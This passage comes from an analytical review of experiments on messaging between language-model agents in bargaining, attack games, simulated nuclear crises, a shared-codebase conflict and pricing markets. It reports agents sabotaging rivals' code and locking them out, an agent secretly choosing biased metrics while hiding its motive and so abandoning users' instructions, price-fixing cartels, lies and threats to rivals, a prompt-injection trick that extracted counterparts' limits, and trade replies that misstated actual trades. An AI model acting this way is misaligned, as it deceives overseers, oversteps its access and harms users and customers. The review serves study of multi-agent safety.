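The competition doesn't prove that warm messages cause deals, because the entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Warm agents also earned less per deal, which suggests that they conceded more, so softer demands may explain some of the deals credited to warmth. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving agents the same limits and the same schedule of offers and changing only the tone of their messages.

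Vaccaro and colleagues also found that longer conversations were more likely to end in an impasse. As with the road game, disagreement could have caused the longer conversations, since agents that can't agree keep talking.

After seeing how their agents did in the preliminary round, entrants made them less warm and more dominant on average. The share of negotiations ending in a deal then fell from 75% for the table in the preliminary round to 68% for the chair in the final round. The researchers attributed the lower rates in the final round to more complex negotiations, but the chair negotiation, like the table one, was only about price. The harsher instructions may have contributed, although the item and the prices had also changed.

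Warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a negotiator in that position may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful.

Some agents used messages to exploit a weakness in the other side. One inserted instructions into its messages that got its counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer. It was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% of agents on how counterparts rated the experience of negotiating with it.

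### Opening high and then conceding

The results of a second large tournament seem at first to favour toughness. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models haggled over 600 products, in every pairing and both roles. The paper dates from April and the models from 2025, though Yale was still publicising the analysis in December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026).

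Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum. If the minimum is $100 and the maximum is $200, the surplus is $100, and a price of $177 gives the seller 77% of it. The agents made binding offers through one tool and sent messages through another, so the researchers could track demands without interpreting the messages.

OpenAI's o3 made the most demanding opening offers and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it started at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the other models started at about twice theirs. It captured 77.0% of the surplus in its deals and reached agreement in 95.6% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, compared with 98.0% as a buyer.

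In the terms used above, o3 bargained hard without escalating. Its high openings did little harm because it came down quickly. As a seller, it gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other model. With a minimum of $100, an agent following o3's averages would open at $304, then ask for $192, then $141. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43% per round as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role, at 91.7%.

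Giving way quickly didn't guarantee a deal either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, but it captured only 24.3% of the surplus and reached agreement in 86.4% of the cases where a deal was possible, the worst result on both measures. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that agreeable buyers do badly all round. But they measured concessions only in negotiations that ended in a valid deal, so their measure of concession speed leaves out the negotiations where Flash failed to reach one.

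Pressure sometimes led agents to accept deals they should have refused. In 200 of the 600 listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. This never happened when o3 played both sides. Giving in when an agent should walk away is the opposite failure to escalating, but it would count as a success if only breakdowns were measured.

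The two tournaments conflict less than they appear to. Vaccaro's team varied the instructions and kept the model the same, while the Yale-led team gave every model the same instructions, including to open aggressively and pace concessions. An agent can open with an extreme price, concede steadily and remain polite throughout. Neither study had a condition without messages, so neither shows how much the words contributed beyond the offers.

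Some evidence suggests that the offers matter more than the messages. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 employees, some of whom asked for a friendly negotiator and others for an aggressive one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, these instructions barely mattered. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but only because they started with higher asking prices. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, the choice of model again affected outcomes more than the instructions did.

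*LLM Rationalis?* comes closest to providing a control for haggling without messages, because it compared people with four language models both in ordinary language and with numerical offers alone. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to open at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of their bargaining power or the context. If this pattern is as general as the paper suggests, much of what looks like aggression in a transcript may be present before the other side sends its first message.

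## Threats, pledges and truces between agents that can harm each other

When agents bargain over price, the worst either can do is refuse to deal, but agents that share a codebase or a border can also attack, block or punish each other. In the trucking game, the gates left both players poorer and talking did not undo the losses, so messages between agents might also fail in settings like these, or make things worse.

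### Attack or do nothing

One study of this kind, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* by Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford, includes a control condition without messages. In each period, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful partner, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other attacked.

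The prompt only ranked the four outcomes and left out whether the benefits of peaceful periods add up. Suppose the outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the benefits add up, two peaceful periods are worth 6, more than the 5 from one successful attack. If only the final outcome counts, an agent gains nothing by waiting and risks letting the other strike first. Chupilkin stopped every game after ten periods, but the agents knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

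In one condition, each agent's messages went into a public log that both could read. Each model played 20 games with the log and 20 without:

| Model | Games ending in an attack, silent | Games ending in an attack, with log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | 65% | 42.5% |

For every model, the log made attacks less common or left their frequency unchanged. Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the attacks makes that hard to believe. Agents could read the log only from the second period onwards, yet 51 of the 52 silent games that ended in an attack ended in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 with a log. Among the games that continued past the first period, one of 29 silent games and one of 47 games with a log ended in an attack, so there were almost no later attacks for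 the messages to prevent.

Something about having a log must have restrained the agents before they read it. They may have expected to talk later, which an immediate attack would rule out, or the description of a shared log may have made the game sound more cooperative. Writing a message can't be the whole cause, because the silent agents also had to fill in a message field, which their partners never saw. In the games run by Lorè and colleagues, by contrast, each agent received its partner's message before choosing. Adding a round of messages before the first period would make the attack game a proper test of what the messages do.

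Both agents attacked in 27 of the silent games but only 7 of the games with a log, while one-sided attacks rose slightly, from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But much of this shift would happen even if the agents chose independently and each attacked less often. If each agent's chance of attacking fell from a half to a fifth, the share of games in which both attacked would fall from 25% to 4%.

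### Pledges and arguments for attack

The models used the log in different ways. GPT-5 proposed rules in 29% of its messages. In one game, it promised never to attack without first posting "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Such a rule would have prevented surprise attacks if both agents had kept it, but an agent that wanted to attack would still have done better by breaking it. GPT-5 Mini mostly repeated one message, saying it would do nothing that period and asking the other agent to do the same. Claude Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and congratulated its partner on each further period of peace. Gemini tended to appeal to the long-term gains both agents would share.

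Agents also used the log to argue for attacking. Nearly half of GPT-5's messages did so, compared with 9% of Gemini's and almost none of Sonnet's. In one GPT-5 game, one agent proposed cooperation while the other wrote that attacking strictly dominated doing nothing and said it was attacking. In a Gemini game, one agent praised lasting peace while the other called attack the most robust strategy for the first period.

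The agents almost certainly wrote these apparently hostile replies at the same moment as the friendly offers and the attacks. The other agent could not have read them in time to respond, so they did not threaten or provoke it. The shares also depend on how long games lasted. A peaceful game produced twenty messages, while a game with a first-period attack produced only two, so a model that attacks less will contribute many more friendly messages.

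Telling agents when the game would end had a larger effect than the log. When Chupilkin told silent agents that there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. In the tenth period, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it should attack. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several agents made this argument in their private notes. In games with no known end and no log, adding a third agent raised the share that ended in an attack to 81%.

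### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave agents many more ways to harm each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each leader chose from 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne measured escalation by giving each action a score between −95 and 1,000, which the agents didn't see.

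The rules reward aggression. The side that chooses the higher-scoring action gains territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but one side gains exactly the territory the other loses. This makes the game close to zero-sum, so the leaders have little reason to believe each other's messages.

No agent ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules also help explain the result, because an agent that concedes loses territory unless its rival concedes at least as much, and it gets nothing in return. In several scenarios, the leaders were also warned that backing down would lose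 them their allies or invite new challenges.

### Measuring deception by what agents announced

Each turn, an agent announced an action, added a conditional statement such as a threat, and made a short public declaration. It then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The rival saw both the announcement and the action only on the next turn, so the announcement couldn't warn or mislead it about the current turn, but could affect how much it trusted later announcements.

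Payne measured deception by the gap between the two scores and counted them as matching if they were within 50 points:

| Model | Action matched announcement | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Payne describes Claude as cunning because it usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. At low levels, 84% of its actions matched its announcements, while in the middle range 70% went further.

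Part of this contrast comes from the scale. A leader that announces a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sends troops across the border (50) counts as honest, while one that announces a nuclear test (250) and instead makes a nuclear threat (350) counts as deceptive, although it moved only one step up the list. Sorting turns by the action taken also exaggerates the pattern, because the most aggressive actions will tend to fall on turns where the agent exceeded its announcement.

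Accidents can look like deception too. When an agent chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one. In one of Payne's main examples of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear campaign scored at 725 and chose that action. An accident turned it into all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000, so the published record of the turn shows an announcement of 725 followed by an action of 1,000.

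### What threats achieved

Twenty of the 21 games reached Payne's threshold score for tactical nuclear use. A higher score can mean a more frightening threat rather than more harm, because a threat to destroy cities scores 850 and an actual strike on a military target scores only 450. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and an accident caused the final step in two of them.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". After 27% of them, the rival de-escalated on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were about the same. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes cases where the rival carried on as before.

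Every game required agents to make announcements on every turn, so there are no games without announcements to compare against, and nobody knows how often rivals would have de-escalated without a threat. The simulations show that agents threaten each other and escalate when the rules reward it, but they don't show that the threats caused the escalation.

An agent might have calmed its rival by admitting that an escalation was accidental. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. The prompt invited agents to consider revealing this, but none did, and some planned to benefit from seeming reckless. Their rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression, as people tend to do with an opponent's bad behaviour. An admission might still have failed, because a leader that had attacked on purpose would also want its rival to believe the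 attack was an accident. The message would therefore be no more self-signalling than a promise to cooperate in a Stag Hunt.

### Deadlines and the choice of model

GPT-5.2 reached higher peak scores and won more often when a crisis had a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak score was 175, the level for moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. With one, its median was 900 and it won six of eight games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this as one of the most important findings for policy.

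However, the deadline scenarios also had different storylines. In one, each leader was told that the other was about to launch a nuclear strike and that only decisive nuclear action could save them. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The attack game does this better because Chupilkin changed only what the agents knew about the number of periods.

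The models also differed under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A game between two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Each copy of Claude rated the other's statements as credible, but credible statements don't restrain either side if they convey an intention to attack.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Training on such texts is a plausible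 cause of the escalation, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline, since it was presumably trained on much the same material.

### Three agents with one codebase

Unlike these two games, an Anthropic test left agents to discover a conflict for themselves. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs of four hours each.

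No one told the three agents to compete, but their instructions were incompatible, so at most one could finish its task. If each rewrite is worth the same, the compatibility ratio that Yao and colleagues used is therefore 1/3.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and their methods grew more aggressive over time. They shut down each other's programs and disguised their own so that the others would leave them alone. In many runs, one agent locked the others out. One agent running Claude Mythos Preview noted privately that cutting off the others' access would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

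This is a conflict spiral in Pruitt's sense, but the agents started it with actions rather than words. They had not threatened each other or explained what they were trying to do. Each had to guess why another process was interfering with its work, and guessed that it was hostile.

Messages came after the sabotage and often ended the conflict. The agents left notes in shared files and in the descriptions attached to their code changes. In many of the runs that ended well, they worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised for the sabotage, removed it and asked for a human to step in. One agent running Opus 4.8 admitted that, unlike its peers, it had not behaved with integrity.

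Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Those two models left dozens of runs unresolved after four hours, whereas Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

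Runs that ended in a truce weren't always peaceful. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, and that it can take forceful action faster.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the notes caused the truces. All the models could leave notes, and the older ones still failed, so being able to communicate is not enough. An agent may write a conciliatory note only once it is ready to stop, in which case the note is partly a result of that readiness. Anthropic suspects that the older models failed because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. Telling the agents at the outset that two others had different instructions would test this. If the sabotage disappeared, ignorance would have been its main cause,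 but if it continued, the incompatible goals would be enough to cause it.

### When a truce abandons the user

Some truces went against the interests of the agents' own users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to build all three versions and keep whichever performed best. In one run, the agent writing in Rust proposed the contest because it expected to win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

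Counting completed tasks would not distinguish this from a victory by force, since both produce one of the three rewrites. It would rank both above a truce in which all three agents stop and ask a human, which produces none. But stopping lets the people who gave the conflicting instructions choose the language, and they may not know about the conflict until an agent tells them. A high truce rate therefore suggests that agents are avoiding escalation, but it does not necessarily mean a better outcome for users.

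*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a tension in how developers train agents. An agent should resist being talked out of its task by other agents, but if it is too attached to the task, it may fight over a conflict it should report. For example, Claude lied and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic had trained it in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The competition had not changed, so the threats came from the model's training and not simply from having rivals and a way to write to them.

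### Giving threats a harmless target

Since threats may be hard to eliminate, another approach is to reduce the harm they do when they fail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals as a way to do this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the person cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

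Suppose an agent runs Bob's business. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves a local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it costs her the same, and the threat is just as likely to make the agent give in, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

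Some invented numbers show who gains. Say that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and that his agent gives in half the time. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, the expected results are:

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to run advertisements** | −$650 | +$100 |
| **Threat to burn money** | −$150 | +$100 |

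Bob is $500 better off on average and Alice is no worse off. Bob could instead order his agent never to give in, but Alice would then lose her gains, and Bob would suffer the full damage whenever she didn't believe the order or attacked anyway. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is, as he would if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

The scheme depends on Alice believing that the agent treats the two threats alike. If she suspects that it will ignore a threat to burn money, she will go back to the advertisements. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but that would increase his risk if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal. The scheme might also attract more threats, because someone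 whom the law or their conscience would stop from harming Bob might be willing to threaten a harmless act.

Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. But AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule these changes out, so their adoption isn't guaranteed.

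### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues tested methods for getting a language model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. Each came with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money at the same cost to the threatener, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse, and they sampled each answer 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to threats to burn money as often as it had originally given in to ordinary threats, and didn't start giving in to pointless ones.

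The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training the model on examples of the desired answers. The other two split the decision into three steps. The model first decides whether it faces a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites this as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responds in a fresh copy of the conversation that contains only the rewritten threat and doesn't mention surrogate goals. In one of these two methods, the researchers also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

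The separation is meant to stop the model from concluding that it can ignore the surrogate goal. A model that knows the threat can't hurt its user has a good argument for refusing the threatener's demand, but if it refuses on those grounds, threateners have no reason to target the surrogate goal.

Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, with the three-step method just behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, to check whether the agent would start protecting banknotes for their own sake. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by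 more than 10 when it didn't.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to change the instructions before they could run their tests. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now well out of date, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

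The experiment tests only how the target responds to threats. The threats were written in advance, so no second agent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The target also could not make a counter-offer, retaliate or call the police. Those options would make it harder to define what it means to treat the two threats alike. A fuller test would let two agents bargain and measure both how often the threatener chooses the harmless threat and how many threats it makes in total.

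Surrogate goals also work only when a threat comes before the harm. In the attack game, agents struck before anyone could read a warning, and the agents in Anthropic's codebase began their sabotage without making demands. In both cases, a surrogate goal would have had no threat to redirect.

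## When rivals use messages to collude

Some of the truces in Anthropic's codebase experiment ended the conflict between the agents but harmed the people the agents worked for. The same problem can arise in markets, where agents told to compete can use a message channel to agree not to, and customers who have no part in the conversation pay higher prices.

### A price war in numbers

Suppose two identical sellers buy a product at a wholesale price of 10. Fifty customers would pay up to 20 for it, another fifty would pay up to 14, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charge 20, they split the first fifty customers and earn 250 each. A seller that cuts its price to 19 takes all fifty and earns 450, while the other earns nothing. The other seller then has the same reason to cut to 18, and the cuts continue until the price is close to 10 and neither earns much.

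If both cut to 19, they earn 225 each, so the choice between holding at 20 and cutting to 19 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, a promise to hold the price isn't credible. But if the sellers meet repeatedly and any cut starts a permanent price war that wipes out their profits, holding pays when the chance of another round is at least 44%. That threshold rises to 63% with three sellers and 86% with eight, because each gets a smaller share of the sales at the agreed price, while a cheater can still take all the sales.

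The two outcomes compare as follows:

| | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price war (price near 10)** | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| **Agreement (price of 20)** | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Customers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. An agreement raises the sellers' joint efficiency from about 0% to 100%, which would count as a complete success in the earlier games. But customers lose 700, and 200 of that goes to nobody, because the customers who would have paid 14 no longer buy. When agents' choices affect outsiders, anyone who claims that messages led to "better outcomes" has to specify for whom.

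### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with a pricing game of this kind. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent noted that they all paid 10 wholesale, wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

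Anthropic also removed all direct channels, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and connects it to agents' tendency to act alike.

Matching prices alone don't show collusion, because identical sellers in a fierce price war also end up charging the same price, just above 10. If the matched prices were high, the agents didn't need messages to collude, and closing the channel would do little for customers. Anthropic's account doesn't give the price levels with or without the channel, so it is unclear how much the messages added. The listings board also left the agents a way to signal, since a seller could post a high price and see whether the others followed. A stricter control would delay or hide rivals' prices.

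An older experiment, *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), does report prices. Two GPT-4 agents ran competing firms for up to 1,200 rounds. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 8. In the runs the paper describes, silent agents settled at about 7 by round 400, about halfway between the two. Agents that could talk began making price agreements within 30 rounds and ended up near 8. When the researchers removed the channel after 400 rounds of talk, prices fell to between 7 and 8.

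Wu and colleagues called this "spontaneous cooperation", because nobody had told the agents to cooperate. They used the same term for a simulated evacuation in which agents told each other which exits were less crowded. All 100 agents escaped when they could talk, compared with an average of 99.8 when they couldn't. Sharing that information helped the agents without harming anyone else.

Collusion can also weaken as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits priced 36% above the competitive level in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. This fits the rising thresholds in the example above.

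### Sellers who price themselves out of trades

Colluding sellers don't always profit. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all using GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The sellers could message each other in ten sessions but not in another ten.

With messages, the sellers asked for higher prices and their asks became more alike. The average trade price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, but the sellers' total profit fell from about $613 to $451. The confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit, so neither difference is certain.

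The sellers probably lost trades by holding out for more. Dividing their profit by their average margin over $80 suggests they made about 79 trades without messages and 43 with them, out of a possible 150. By that estimate, the buyers' total gain fell from roughly $980 to $410. Messages may therefore have left both sides worse off, although sellers who could talk turned more of their high asks into profit near the end.

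The sellers raised their demands after talking to each other, not in response to anything the buyers did, so this was not escalation in the sense used here. But the buyers still faced higher demands because the sellers could communicate.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested how oversight and threats affected prices. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the sellers' messages lowered the average price to $86.24. A message from the chief executive, threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins, raised it to $96.26. With both, the price was $96.16, so the warning had almost no effect on sellers that had also received the threat.

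Blocking messages between sellers may also lead them to collude with buyers instead. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested thirteen models in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. A language model that reviewed the logs rated between 19% and 75% of games as strongly collusive, depending on the model playing. Sellers set price floors and took turns getting the best trades. When they could no longer message each other, some arranged prices with a particular buyer, at the expense of rival sellers. The study doesn't describe any games played entirely without messages, so it doesn't show how much the chat changed prices.

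### Price agreements that agents broke

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In an account that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

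If customers always bought the cheapest drink, the one-cent cut would nearly triple Sol's profit for as long as the others held their price. Sol's margin would fall from 65 cents to 64, but it would make all the sales instead of a third of them.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, so breaking deals didn't obviously hurt it. Such betrayals can start a conflict spiral between the agents, but customers benefit when a price agreement breaks, because a price war makes drinks cheaper.

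Ignorance of the law doesn't fully explain the agents' collusion. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar behaviour from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

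### Talk without punishment

A price agreement is more likely to last if cheating is unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026) therefore test for collusion in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by examining how agents respond to cheating. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compare how its rival behaves in the original and the copy. The rival is enforcing a cartel if its response makes cheating unprofitable.

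Prices alone aren't enough to tell whether sellers are colluding. In one comparison, two pairs of trained sellers both charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profits, but only one pair responded to price cuts. Testing how the sellers in Anthropic's experiment respond to price cuts could show whether their matched prices were collusive.

Tran and Yu also tested cheap talk in a trading game. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and then place orders. Large orders move the price against both of them, so a cartel would trade less than two competitors. The talking traders were copies of Qwen3-8B or Mistral-7B that followed a prompt, without the reinforcement learning used in other parts of the study.

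Each version had 40 sessions of 200 periods. In every period, a trader could send a message of up to 30 words, which the other read one period later. A language model coded 300 messages from each version. The table leaves out messages that gave the asset's value as zero, since trading little is then the best choice anyway.

| Traders | Propose acting together | Propose trading more | Propose trading less | Threats or conditions |
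|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, seeing each other's orders | 84% | 54% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen, seeing only total orders | 79% | 55% | 24% | 0% |
| Mistral, seeing each other's orders | 16% | 18% | 16% | 6% |

In most of its messages, Qwen proposed the opposite of what a cartel needs, although the messages sound collusive. In one typical message, it suggested that the two traders coordinate on buying, which would raise the price for both. Mistral's conditional messages were mostly taunts or promises to do the opposite of what the other trader did. No trader threatened to punish the other for ordering more than they had agreed.

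Tran and Yu don't compare the talking traders' profits with those of silent ones, so the effect of talk on profits is unknown. Talk didn't produce a cartel, though. The study's index of trading volume implies that the two Qwen versions ordered about 2.6 and 2.2 times the competitive amount, and Mistral about 1.6 times. Under the game's pricing rule, two traders that both order more than 1.5 times the competitive amount push the price above the asset's value, so the Qwen traders, at least, would have lost money on average.

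Talk didn't lead to punishment either. When the researchers forced one Qwen trader to place its most profitable order, the change was profitable and the other trader showed no measurable response. The Mistral estimates were too imprecise to rule out a response. But none of these traders was restraining its trading, so they had no agreement to enforce. The result is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do if they could exchange messages.

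In a separate pricing game without messages, GPT-5.2, a stronger model, punished cheating by fully matching a rival's 10% price cut one period later, which limits how long a cheater can gain from undercutting. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

Tran and Yu point out that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to. Removing a message channel could therefore leave customers paying high prices and eliminate the clearest evidence of an agreement.

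### Appeals to loss and blame

An agent may also join a scheme that someone else proposes, and the wording of the proposal can matter. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B act as a silver trader for Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real lawsuit over silver prices. Six times per simulation, the agent received a scripted request from a rival bank, UBS, to help move the price.

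The agent also held clients' stop-loss orders, which trigger a trade automatically when the price reaches a set level. Pushing the price down to that level forces a client to sell cheaply. Margolin changed the wording of UBS's messages and ran ten simulations of each version:

| Framing | What the first request added | Agent traded as asked | Total client losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5% | $0.76 million |
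| Gain | Both banks profit if the price drops | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Credit | The same, and the agent's trades will make it happen | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Loss | Both banks lose if the price stays up | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Blame | The same, and UBS is relying on the agent to change that | 33% | $2.81 million |

Three framings differed significantly from the neutral one, but the gain framing did not. In the road negotiations that broke down, agents often answered pushy messages by raising their claims. Here, pressure made the agent more likely to give in to its rival, which harmed its clients.

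In the published example of a blame message, the added words framed the request and also misled the agent about its own payoffs, because the agent held no silver and had nothing to lose if the price stayed up.

The agent's replies were a poor guide to its trades, so someone monitoring only the messages would have missed most of the harmful ones. With the loss framing, it agreed in words to 20 of the 60 requests and traded as asked on 15, but it did both on only two. With the blame framing, it traded as asked on 20 requests but agreed to none of those 20 in its replies.

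Pressure from the agent's own management, in memos about the desk's recent profits or losses, increased the agent's trading before the day's first chat by 10 to 19 times but did not make it more likely to go along with UBS. Support from a second bank more than doubled participation under the credit framing, from 18% to 40%, but had no significant effect under the other framings.

These effects may be specific to Gemma. Margolin repeated the main experiment with Ministral 3 14B, using five simulations per framing. Ministral traded as asked on 27% of requests with the neutral framing and 13% to 33% with the other framings, and none of the differences was significant.

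## How language models differ from people

The experiments with people suggest that talk helps players who mainly want to earn something, but stops helping when they want to win or can profit from doing harm. To find out whether language models differ, researchers would have to test people and models in the same game, with aligned and with opposed objectives, each with and without messages. These eight conditions would yield one value of *D*, the difference of differences, for people and another for models. A clearly lower value for models would mean that opposed objectives reduce the benefit of messages more for models than for people.

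None of the studies described below fills all eight cells. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues come fairly close, because both people and GPT-4 agents played their apple-picking game with and without messages. People looked after the shared trees better than the models did. Messages helped both groups, but people less, since they already coordinated well in silence. Neither group used messages much to make joint commitments and check them. The scenarios varied the disruptions players faced, so they show little about players who want different things.

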